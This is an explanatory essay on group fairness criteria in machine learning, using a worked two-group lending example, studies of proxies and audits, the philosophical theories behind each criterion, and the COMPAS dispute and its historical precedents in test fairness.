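# Group fairness constraints in machine learning and the normative assumptions behind them

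## What a group fairness constraint is

A group fairness constraint requires a machine learning model's results to match in some respect across groups of people, such as men and women. Depending on the constraint, the model might have to approve loans for the same share of each group, make mistakes about each group at the same rate, or assign scores that mean the same thing for each group. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use models to sort people, and a constraint limits how much the results may differ for groups that have historically faced discrimination.

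The idea predates machine learning. Researchers in educational testing developed criteria closely related to today's in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023). Dozens of criteria have appeared since. Five recur often, and each rests on a different view of which inequalities a decision-maker must remove and which it may leave alone. All five are statements about averages. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey for practitioners, points out that such criteria protect the average member of a group but guarantee nothing to any individual.

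### From a person's data to a decision

A model is trained on records of past cases. A lender's records contain what the lender knew about each borrower at the time, such as income and credit history, and whether the borrower repaid. The known information makes up the features, and repayment is the outcome the model tries to predict. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. The training algorithm fits a function from the features to the outcome. Given a new applicant's features, the trained model produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay.

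To turn scores into decisions, the lender sets a threshold and selects everyone whose score is at or above it. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default loses it c. A loan to someone who will repay with probability s makes money on average when s × g > (1 − s) × c, or equivalently when s > c / (c + g). If g and c are equal, the threshold is one half. Barocas and colleagues illustrate lending with a loss six times the gain, which gives a threshold of 6/7, or about 0.86.

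### A lender with two groups

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and its model gives only three scores. Each score is accurate in both groups, so 20% of the people who score 0.2 in either group would repay, and likewise for the other two scores.

| Score | Applicants in A | Would repay | Applicants in B | Would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 500 | 100 |
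| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 590 | 1,000 | 410 |

The base rates are therefore 59% and 41%. (The table counts who would repay if everybody got a loan, which a real lender never learns about the people it turns away.)

The lender approves everyone with a score of 0.5 or above. Most banks would set a higher threshold because defaults are costly, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple. Four rates describe the result. The selection rate is the share of a group that is approved. The true positive rate is the share approved among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share approved among people who would not. The last rate is the share of approved borrowers who repay.

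| Rate | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 800 of 1,000 = 80% | 500 of 1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 550 of 590 = 93.2% | 310 of 410 = 75.6% |
| False positive rate | 250 of 410 = 61.0% | 190 of 590 = 32.2% |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 550 of 800 = 68.8% | 310 of 500 = 62.0% |

The lender makes 1,300 loans in all, and borrowers repay 860 of them. It turns down 40 people in A who would have repaid, and 100 in B. Since B also has fewer creditworthy applicants, each of them is about 3.6 times as likely to be turned down as a creditworthy applicant from A.

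The false positive rates differ in the opposite direction, with A's nearly double B's. A "positive" in this example is someone who repays, so a false positive is a loan that isn't repaid. Many credit models predict default instead, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion.

### Five criteria

D = 1 means that the lender selects a person, Y = 1 means that the person repays, S is the person's score and G is their group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender selects someone, given that they belong to group A.

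Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender's rates, 80% and 50%, are far from equal. In practice people often impose a looser version of the constraint, which allows the two rates to differ by a small margin or requires the lower rate to be at least a given fraction of the higher. A common fraction is 0.8, after the "80 percent rule" in discussions of American discrimination law. The lender's ratio is 0.625, which is below that threshold.

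Equal opportunity, as a criterion, asks for equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The definition comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). For loans, they interpret it to mean that people who will repay should have an equal chance of getting the loan. It doesn't constrain how the lender treats people who will default. The lender misses this criterion by 17.6 percentage points. The political ideal of the same name is much broader.

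Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds the matching condition for people who would not repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The lender fails both halves. Hardt and colleagues emphasize that a perfect predictor always satisfies their two criteria. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It would still violate demographic parity, because it would approve 59% of A and 41% of B.

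Calibration within groups is a condition on the scores, whatever the threshold. In every group, people with score s have the outcome at rate s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

The lender meets this constraint by construction. Real models often come close without anyone trying, since a model that predicts well has to get the rates right at each score. But Barocas and colleagues add the condition that group membership must be detectable from the model's inputs.

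Predictive parity asks that among selected people, an equal share in each group has the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

*The Fairness Field Guide* puts this criterion in the same family as calibration, but this lender fails to satisfy it even though its scores are calibrated. The figures are 68.8% for A and 62.0% for B. They differ because the threshold groups together applicants who score 0.5 and 0.8, and the mix of scores differs between A and B. Of A's 800 approved applicants, 500 have the higher score, compared with 200 of B's 500.

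So the rule meets one criterion of the five, and with these base rates no lending rule could meet them all.

Each of these checks needs only the counts in the first table. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend on the joint statistics of decision (or score), group and outcome, and not on what the features are or how the model uses them. The criteria are therefore easy to check on a model whose workings are secret, but they can't identify the causes of any differences between groups. A lender that scored everyone honestly on income and a lender that set out to keep group B away could in principle produce the same table.

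### Why deleting the group label leaves the gaps

The lender above already applies one threshold to everybody without looking at the group, so the 30-point gap in selection comes entirely from the scores. Hiding the group from the model, the obvious remedy, would change the gap only if a model trained without the group label gave different scores.

Removing the group attribute from a classifier's inputs often leaves its decisions nearly unchanged. Hardt and colleagues dismiss this approach, "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are other features that reveal the group. No single feature has to reveal much. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with features that follow a bell curve in both groups, with slightly different averages. If the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation and the groups are equally large, one such feature lets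 a classifier guess the group correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A hundred independent features of the same kind raise that to 84%, and four hundred to about 98%. A browsing history or a full credit file can easily contain that many features.

The strength of the encodings varies a good deal between real datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the missing group label from the remaining features. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in a widely used census dataset on income, 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays, 0.79 for age group in a German credit dataset, and only 0.69 for race in data from COMPAS, an American tool for estimating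 whether defendants will reoffend. For comparison, the lender's three-valued score alone gives an AUC of 0.695, because 500 of the 700 people who score 0.8 belong to A and 500 of the 700 who score 0.2 belong to B.

A feature that stands in for the group in this way is a proxy, and a recent experiment on mortgage applications shows neighbourhood acting as one. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four language models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood, which had a large minority population in one and was mostly White in the other, with similar relative income and in the same metropolitan area. The prompt never mentioned the applicant's race. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. In the worst case, the denial rate was 54.7% for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New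 York and 34.0% for the mostly White ones. Telling the models to disregard neighbourhood demographics roughly halved the average gap in one model and slightly widened it in another.

The prompts in that experiment stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright, which is about as obvious as a proxy can be. They also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood, and the models were small ones that a lender would be unlikely to choose today. The exact figures probably do not carry over to systems in use, but the mechanism should, at least wherever a model receives this kind of information.

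One could also delete the proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes this as the usual practice among lenders. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company, so this is an industry view. The objection is that proxies tend to be useful. The length of someone's credit history can reveal their age, which American lenders may not use to discriminate, but it also helps predict repayment. Credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups, and practitioners accept them anyway. It is also hard to list the features to remove, because some proxies work only in combination, and others reveal the group for a small subset of people while showing little correlation overall.

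The case for deleting proxies is stronger when the training records are unfair. Ceccon and colleagues simulated this by relabelling good outcomes in the disadvantaged group as bad ones. When they relabelled every good outcome among women in the census income data, where proxies for gender are strong, the gap in true positive rates rose from 8 points to 55. In the COMPAS data, where proxies for race are weak, the gap hardly changed. Removing the features most correlated with the group reduced the damage.

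Removing race and gender from a model can also cause harm, and it is hard to predict who will be harmed. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform that leaves both out of its model. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they rebuilt a "blind" model from the same features. It underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and somewhat overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender fixed the calibration but barely changed overall accuracy (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667), so a check on accuracy alone would have missed the problem. They estimate that the blind model helped Black applicants and hurt women, since adding race and gender would lower approvals by 3 points for Black applicants and raise them by 1.5 points for women. They had to infer race and gender from names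 and addresses, which adds some noise to these results.

Together, the audit and the work on redundant encodings suggest that deleting the group label changes little if the remaining features encode the group well, but can make the same score mean different things in different groups if they encode it badly. There is no reason to expect equal selection rates or equal error rates in either case, so anyone who wants them has to impose them.

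### Three places to intervene

The first place to intervene is the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) mentions reweighting, which makes some records count for more in training, and augmentation, which adds records. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes two blunter methods: removing features that correlate strongly with the group, and changing some of the disadvantaged group's negative outcomes to positive before training.

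A developer can also change the training itself, which normally minimizes prediction error. The developer can restrict training to functions whose gap between groups stays below a chosen limit, or add a penalty that grows with the gap. Barocas and colleagues note that this can give the most useful model for a given constraint, since the algorithm accounts for both the error and the gap from the start. However, the developer needs the raw data and control of the training process, and the methods tend to suit only particular types of model.

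The third option, post-processing, leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the new decision depends only on the person's score and group, with a random draw where necessary. The lender might, for instance, give each group its own threshold. Designing the adjustment requires knowing how scores, groups and outcomes are jointly distributed in the population, which the first table above shows for the example lender.

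Post-processing is common because many organisations can't change anything else. A bank that buys credit scores from a vendor gets the scores but not the training data or the code. According to a figure cited by Agarwal and colleagues, 63% of mortgage lenders that use AI rely on third-party systems. Even a bank that built its own model may not want to retrain it and repeat all the testing. Post-processing can also produce a rule as good as any other method could. Hardt and colleagues prove this for equalized odds when the original scores are as accurate as the features allow.

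The standard objection to post-processing is that it openly treats people differently by group at the moment of decision. It does, but the alternatives may differ from it less than they seem to. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for a broad class of fairness measures, taken one at a time, the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's benefit all use a separate threshold for each group, whatever technique produces them. They also examined a model whose training pushed selection rates together without access to the group label. Its decisions were still close to those of separate group thresholds, presumably through proxies. This was one example on one dataset, but it suggests that moving the intervention into training can make group-specific treatment harder to see without removing it.

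### The steps in imposing a constraint

The first step in imposing a group fairness constraint on a model is to choose a criterion, the groups it covers and the outcome it refers to. The second is to measure the gaps between groups, which requires data on group membership. These data can be hard to get. American lenders, for example, are not allowed to collect them outside mortgage lending, so Coots and colleagues had to use estimates. The last step is to adjust the gaps by moving thresholds or changing the scores.

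The lender next has to measure how much harm the adjustment does and to whom. It counts the additional loans, the additional defaults, and any applicants who lose a loan they would otherwise have had. It also has to check that the law allows the adjustment. Some legal systems restrict the use of group membership in the decision itself, so a lender that checks late may have built something it cannot use. The lender has to keep checking the adjusted model once it is running, because the mix of applicants changes over time, partly in response to the lender's own decisions, and a borrower who defaults carries the damaged credit record into the next application.

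## What each criterion assumes about equality and merit

The lender's rule meets one of the five criteria, and which of the four failures matter depends on what the lender owes its applicants. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break this into three main questions: what good the lender is handing out, which differences between people justify unequal shares of it, and what pattern the shares should follow. They add the choice of groups to compare, and ask that group membership be a plausible direct or indirect cause of the inequality. Anyone who imposes a criterion has answered all of these questions, knowingly or not.

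### The good, the claim and the pattern

An applicant can end up in four situations, depending on whether the lender approves them and whether they would repay. Baumann and colleagues give each situation a value for the applicant, which they call utility:

U = w11 × D × Y + w10 × D × (1 − Y) + w01 × (1 − D) × Y + w00 × (1 − D) × (1 − Y)

Here w11 is the value of getting a loan and repaying it, and w10 is the value of getting one and defaulting. Being refused a loan has value w01 for someone who would have repaid it and w00 for someone who would have defaulted.

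The next step is to specify a "claim differentiator", a characteristic that determines how strong a claim each person has to the good. People with the same value of this characteristic have equal claims. The final step is to compare the average of U across groups, among people with equal claims. All five criteria require those averages to be equal, so all five are egalitarian in form, but they differ in what they treat as the good and what they treat as the basis for a claim to it.

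| Criterion | The good | Who has an equal claim to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Being approved | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | Being approved | Everyone who would repay |
| Equalized odds | Being approved | Everyone who would repay and, separately, everyone who would not |
| Predictive parity | Repaying rather than defaulting | Everyone the lender approves |
| Calibration within groups | Repaying rather than defaulting | Everyone with the same score |

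For demographic parity, w11 and w10 are 1 and the other two values are 0. A group's average utility is then its selection rate, 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B. If one keeps these values but counts only the people who would repay, the averages become the true positive rates, 0.932 and 0.756. (Calibration within groups goes a little beyond equality, because each average also has to equal the score.)

The last two rows look odd as moral claims. Under predictive parity, an applicant's claim depends on the lender's decision, and the comparison excludes everyone the lender turned down. Both rows probably read more naturally as conditions on what an approval or a score means.

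According to Baumann and colleagues, equal opportunity in lending assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who will repay have a claim to one, and that the consequences for people who default can be ignored. The last assumption is doubtful. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2023) treats a loan as a benefit to someone who can repay it and a harm to someone who will default.

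Suppose an applicant gains 1 from a loan they repay, loses 1 from a default, and neither gains nor loses from a refusal. Under the lender's present rule, A's average gain is (550 − 250) / 1,000 = 0.30, and B's is (310 − 190) / 1,000 = 0.12. To reach demographic parity by raising B's selection rate to 80%, the lender would have to approve 300 more people in B, all of whom score 0.2. Sixty would repay and 240 would default, bringing B's average down to −0.06. The extra loans would help B only if a borrower lost less than a quarter as much from a default as they gained from a repaid loan.

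Baumann and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical cancer drug whose side effects can be worse than going untreated. The drug helps a patient on average only if the chance of avoiding side effects is at least one half, and the hospital already treats everyone above that level. Raising the treatment rate of a minority that suffers side effects more often would mean giving the drug to people it would harm on average.

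### Patterns other than equality

Political philosophers have proposed several patterns of distribution besides equality, and Baumann and colleagues turn three of them into constraints. Maximin selects the decision rule under which the worst-off group does as well as possible. Prioritarianism selects the rule that maximizes a weighted sum of the groups' average utilities, with a weight above 1 on the worst-off group. Sufficientarianism requires every group's average utility to reach a minimum level and allows any inequality above it.

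With the values above, approving someone is worth 0.6 to them on average if they score 0.8, nothing if they score 0.5, and −0.6 if they score 0.2. No lending rule can therefore raise A's average above 0.30 or B's above 0.12, and the present rule already achieves both. It satisfies maximin, prioritarianism, and, for any floor up to 0.12, sufficientarianism. It fails equality because the two averages differ by 0.18, and the lender could close that gap only by levelling down, which means making A worse off without making B better off.

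The patterns differ in another way when loans are scarce. If the lender could make only 500 loans, it would have 700 applicants with a score of 0.8 to choose from and would earn the same from any of them. Under both maximin and prioritarianism, it would lend to B's 200 first. Under strict equality, it would limit A to 200 loans as well, and either leave the remaining 100 loans unmade or give them to people who gain nothing on average.

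### What people are owed

These answers come from older disputes about justice. The least demanding view in common use is formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents". It requires that positions be open to everyone and that applicants be judged only on attributes relevant to the position. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an employer that ignores gender and sets the same educational requirement for everyone. The employer satisfies formal equality of opportunity even if prejudice keeps women out of higher education.

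In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that formal equality of opportunity is not enough. He defends *fair* equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. This standard considers how people acquired their qualifications. Differences in talent may still lead to unequal rewards, provided the arrangement works to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Rawls is both a liberal and an egalitarian because his theory starts from individual rights and requires a special justification for inequality.

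Luck egalitarians ask why talent should be exempt, since nobody chooses it. They hold that an inequality is just only if it results from choices people are responsible for. They disagree about what to equalize. Ronald Dworkin argued for resources in *What Is Equality?* (1981), Richard Arneson for opportunities for welfare (1989), and G. A. Cohen for access to "advantage", which covers resources and welfare (1989).

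Heidari and colleagues use four job applicants to contrast Rawls with a luck egalitarian proposal by the economist John Roemer. Alice and Bob have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. A Rawlsian employer that treats education as a measure of effort gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Roemer would compare people by their rank within their group. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so Alice and Ben should have the same prospects, and Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice.

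The line between luck and choice is hard to draw, and some critics deny that it is the right line. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of people who give up paid work to care for dependants. They chose to, but it seems wrong to leave them to bear the whole cost. (Anderson's own alternative is relational equality, which concerns people's standing towards one another more than the size of their shares.)

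Among libertarians, Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have justly and exchanged it freely, whatever pattern results. Milton and Rose Friedman, in *Free to Choose* (1980), support careers open to talents and reject equal outcomes as a goal. Writers on machine learning often combine these positions into a liberal demand for one impartial rule, whatever its results. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) counts both anti-discrimination laws and policies against affirmative action as expressions of this demand.

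The combination is a little loose because, as Heidari and colleagues point out, the libertarian principle leaves a private firm free to use any algorithm, even one that takes race and gender into account, as long as it violates nobody's rights. A private lender's duty to be impartial comes from formal equality of opportunity instead. Baumann and colleagues' framework also leaves out Nozick's theory, and they say it is unclear how anyone could express it as a fairness criterion. This is unsurprising, because a criterion tests the pattern of results, while Nozick judges results by how they came about.

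### Matching the views to the criteria

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) is the best-known attempt to connect assumptions to criteria. It separates the qualities a decision-maker would like to know about, such as an applicant's perseverance, from what the decision-maker can observe, such as answers to a survey on perseverance. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, the decision-maker has to assume something about them. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the observations are accurate enough to compare people. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same distribution of the underlying qualities, so any observed gap comes from the way people were measured.

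Friedler and colleagues prove that equalizing results across groups avoids discrimination if the groups are in fact equal, an assumption they call "we're all equal". If the groups aren't equal, the same constraint discriminates against whichever group performs better, because its members receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group. They also allow a second reading of the assumption, in which the groups differ today but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. They use the same name and the same mathematics for both readings.

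Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that the moral reasons are not the same for measurement bias, which makes equally able groups look different, and "life's bias", which makes people with equal potential at birth grow up with different abilities. Some of life's bias may be just. For example, if parents in one culture read to their children more often, the resulting advantage arguably wrongs nobody. The natural rule would then be to impose demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has caused the observed difference between them.

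They then argue that this rule fails in both directions. In their first counterexample, discrimination forces mothers from one group to live near chemical factories, and the pollution makes a severe disorder more common among their children. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with recurrent migraines. A perfectly accurate test would select more of that group for treatment. This difference in treatment rates comes from injustice, yet nobody has reason to want a different decision, because enforcing parity would mean treating some healthy children or leaving some sick ones untreated.

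In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city, where each drone is more likely to save someone, and the other mostly in the suburbs. Sending drones wherever they save the most lives gives city dwellers perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. No injustice caused the two groups to live apart, but everyone needs rescue equally, and Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for moving towards equal chances. They admit that this case is weaker, since doing so saves fewer lives.

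Both examples apply only partly to lending. Refusing a loan to someone who would default may spare them harm, much as the accurate test spares healthy children the migraines. But no lender has a perfect predictor, and the 100 creditworthy people in B whom the lender refuses have a complaint that nobody in the medical case has. Loans are also rarely as urgent as rescue, so demographic parity in lending needs a justification other than equal need. Binns similarly says that equal search rates at airports may matter for social solidarity even if base rates differ, while most people accept some unequal results in hiring or insurance.

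Heidari and colleagues match criteria to theories by asking what people are morally accountable for. In their account, Rawls's principle implies equalized odds if people are accountable for the actual outcome, such as repayment, and demographic parity if everyone is equally deserving. They connect luck egalitarianism to a version of predictive parity that also covers the people turned down, assuming that the model's *prediction* measures what people are accountable for. Their example is a model that predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an exam.

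Most of the moral content in this mapping is in its assumptions, and changing them changes which criterion follows. Suppose the lender follows Roemer, treating an applicant's score as the measure of effort and comparing people by rank within their group. It might approve the top half of each group, which is everyone with 0.8 in A and everyone with 0.5 or 0.8 in B. Selection rates are then equal at 50%, so luck egalitarianism leads to demographic parity, whereas Heidari and colleagues derived predictive parity from it.

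Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the choice of criterion depends on why outcomes differ between groups. If unjust social structures caused the difference, demographic parity is appropriate. If people's own choices caused it, equal calibration is appropriate because it lets scores differ as much as outcomes do. This seems the more useful guide for a lender, since one could investigate the cause.

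Researchers also disagree about which tradition demographic parity belongs to. The mappings above all give it an egalitarian rationale, but *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have used it to express the liberal idea of equal treatment, and argues that this is a mistake. To equalize outcomes when one group has better prospects, a model may have to prefer some individuals over others because of their group. The lender example shows this, since a single threshold led to unequal selection rates.

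Mougan and colleagues' replacement breaks each person's score down into the contributions of the separate features and requires those contributions to have the same distribution in both groups. This can catch a model that favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another so that the totals match, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses that case to defend the measure. But Mougan and colleagues also prove that every model that meets their condition meets demographic parity. A lender that scored everyone honestly by the same formula would fail the test merely because incomes differed between the groups, though neither Nozick nor the Friedmans would call its scoring unequal treatment.

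### Three explanations of one gap

In the lending example, 59% of group A and 41% of group B repay. Three possible reasons for this difference follow, with the response each view most plausibly supports.

| View | Faulty repayment records | Past exclusion from good jobs | Free choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal equality of opportunity | Correct the records, then use calibrated scores and one threshold | Calibrated scores and one threshold | Calibrated scores and one threshold |
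| Rawls | Correct the records; demographic parity until then | Reform of schools and jobs; demographic parity as a stopgap | Equalized odds |
| Luck egalitarianism | Correct the records; demographic parity until then | Demographic parity | Calibration, or possibly equal opportunity |

**Faulty records.** Binns imagines a bank whose clerks are more lenient about men's late payments than women's. If similar bias made 180 people in group B look like defaulters when they would repay, the true base rate would be 59% in both groups. This is unfair under all three views. Even formal equality requires the lender to judge people on relevant attributes, and this lender misjudges them and loses good customers as a result.

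Until someone corrects the repayment records, any criterion that uses them inherits their errors. B's low scores would count as accurate under calibration, and equal opportunity would protect only those repayers whom the clerks had recorded as repaying. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores the outcome, but it is a crude substitute for correcting the records. If B's true repayment rate were 50%, equal selection rates would overcorrect, which is the risk Friedler and colleagues identify.

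**Past exclusion.** Suppose the records are accurate, and people in B repay less often because employers kept them or their parents out of well-paid jobs. On the formal view, the lender has done nothing wrong. Nozick's theory includes a principle for rectifying past violations of rights, so members of B could have a claim if a law had barred them from certain jobs, presumably against whoever was responsible. An employer who simply declined to hire them would have violated no right.

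For Rawls and the luck egalitarians, the gap is unjust. Heidari and colleagues' case for equalized odds fails here because it requires people to be accountable for whether they repay, which exclusion has partly determined. Demographic parity is the natural candidate, but Rawls's principles apply primarily to a society's main institutions, so they support fixing schools and hiring more directly than they support changing a bank's thresholds. And four out of five applicants in B who score 0.2 would still default, however unjust the reason.

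**Free choices.** Suppose people in B more often choose insecure careers, or borrow for riskier projects, knowing the odds. Luck egalitarians would let the gap stand. Under Binns's mapping, that supports calibration, which the lender already satisfies. There is also a case for equal opportunity. A creditworthy applicant from B is more likely to be refused than one from A, and it is odd to hold that applicant responsible for the gambles of others who look similar on paper. Heidari and colleagues' Rawlsian argument for equalized odds is also strongest here, because repayment now reflects what people are accountable for. With these base rates the lender can't satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, and the dispute over whether calibration is enough is largely about cases like this.

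Binns calls the third explanation "perhaps implausible" for men and women. Hertweck and colleagues question it more generally. They argue that if two groups start with equal potential and one makes different choices on average, something probably caused the difference, and no individual is responsible for that cause.

### Why the counts can't settle it

The lender's counts fit all three explanations equally well, since group criteria can't identify what caused a gap. Hardt and colleagues prove this by describing two situations that most people would judge differently but in which scores, outcomes and group labels have exactly the same joint distribution.

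In the first situation the lender sees two features. One, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, reveals the group and is otherwise unrelated to repayment. The other, such as past financial activity, depends on whether the applicant will repay and is otherwise unrelated to the group. The most accurate score uses both features, so it marks people down for belonging to the group with the lower repayment rate, which many people would call profiling. In the second situation the lender sees only wealth, which differs between the groups and alone determines the chance of repaying. The most accurate score then just reflects wealth, and many people would call that ordinary lending.

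Let the two groups be equally large, with g = 1 for one and g = −1 for the other. Let y = 1 for people who repay and y = −1 for people who don't.

1. In the first situation, the odds of repaying in group g are e^(2g), so about 88% of one group repays and 12% of the other. Financial activity x follows a bell curve with mean y and variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repaying given both features are e^(2(g + x)), so the best way to rank applicants is by r = g + x.
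2. In the second situation, let wealth r have the same distribution within each group that g + x had before, and let the odds of repaying be e^(2r) for everyone, whatever their group.

The distribution of r in each group is the same in both situations, and so is the chance of repaying at each r. Any test that uses only group, outcome and score must therefore reach the same verdict on both. (Converting the odds into a probability gives a score between 0 and 1 and changes nothing.)

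The score r − g satisfies equalized odds in both situations. In the first, subtracting g removes a penalty for group membership and leaves a score based on financial activity. In the second, it adds a group-based correction to a score that had depended only on wealth. Whether that correction is justified depends on why wealth differs, which the data do not record.

The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence. The lender could compare when payments arrived with what its clerks recorded, or study the area's hiring history. Binns argues that this is why judging a gap requires history, sociology and economics, and Weerts and colleagues also hold that the causes can't be deduced from the observed data alone. Even perfect knowledge of the causes wouldn't settle the moral question, as the middle column of the table shows.

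### Fairness to groups and to individuals

Some critics object to all group criteria because they neglect individuals. Under the rule that approves the top half of each group, an applicant from A with a score of 0.5 is denied a loan while one from B with the same score gets one. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition, now known as individual fairness, that would rule this out by requiring similar decisions for people who are similar with respect to the task. Many later papers treat individual and group fairness as goals that a developer has to trade off against each other.

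Binns replies that the two don't conflict in principle. To apply individual fairness, someone has to define which people count as similar, and that requires the same assumptions as choosing a group criterion. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's admissions test scores by 100 points. It can then treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. An individual measure with this adjustment reflects much the same judgement as demographic parity. Conversely, equal calibration, a group criterion, fits the view that equal raw scores deserve equal treatment. The refused applicant from A is really disputing the assumption that injustice lowered B's scores.

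A deeper version of the objection is that each person should be judged on their own circumstances, without generalizing from other people. Binns accepts that group criteria fail this standard, but individual fairness and any predictive model fail it too. The lender treats all 300 people in A who score 0.5 alike, although half of them would not repay. Someone who finds that unacceptable has an argument against using a model for the decision, but no particular reason to prefer one fairness measure to another.

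This reply is convincing about the source of the conflict but less reassuring about what group criteria allow. A lender could meet demographic parity by approving people from B at random, which was one of Dwork and colleagues' original worries. A similarity condition forbids that, however one adjusts for group. But Friedler and colleagues prove that no yes-or-no decision rule can strictly satisfy individual fairness if it approves some people and refuses others, because some nearly identical applicants will get opposite decisions.

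## Choosing between criteria that conflict

A lender that can't satisfy all five criteria has to decide which failures to accept. The best-known argument over such a choice concerns COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), bases the score on a questionnaire about prior arrests, work, housing, drug use and similar matters, but not race. Defendants are scored from 1 to 10 by their estimated risk of reoffending, with 10 the highest risk. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to detain before trial.

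ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) matched the county's scores to arrest records from the two years after scoring and counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| Higher-risk label, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
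| Higher-risk label, among people with a new arrest (true positive rate) | 1,369 of 1,901 = 72.0% | 505 of 966 = 52.3% |
| New arrest, among people with the higher-risk label (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

A "positive" here is a label that can keep someone in jail, not a loan.

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, since those with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have the higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed on the same data that COMPAS comes close to both predictive parity and calibration. (The data had a flaw. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters kept too many reoffenders in the two-year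 sample, which inflates the base rates and the precision but leaves the error rates alone.)

So both claims were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that both sides could appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. ProPublica compared people who later behaved alike, while Northpointe compared people given the same risk label.

### The same argument in the 1960s and 1970s

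Test designers had already debated how to choose between conflicting fairness criteria. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their debate to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether tests for jobs and college places discriminated illegally.

T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for members of a group. She compared admission test scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias, though larger studies later found that the test overpredicted Black students' grades. Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's definition ignored the unequal error rates that arise when groups succeed at different rates. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in every group. The example lender meets Cleary's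 criterion because its scores are accurate in both groups, but it fails Thorndike's because it approves 1.36 applicants in group A for every one who would repay, and 1.22 in group B.

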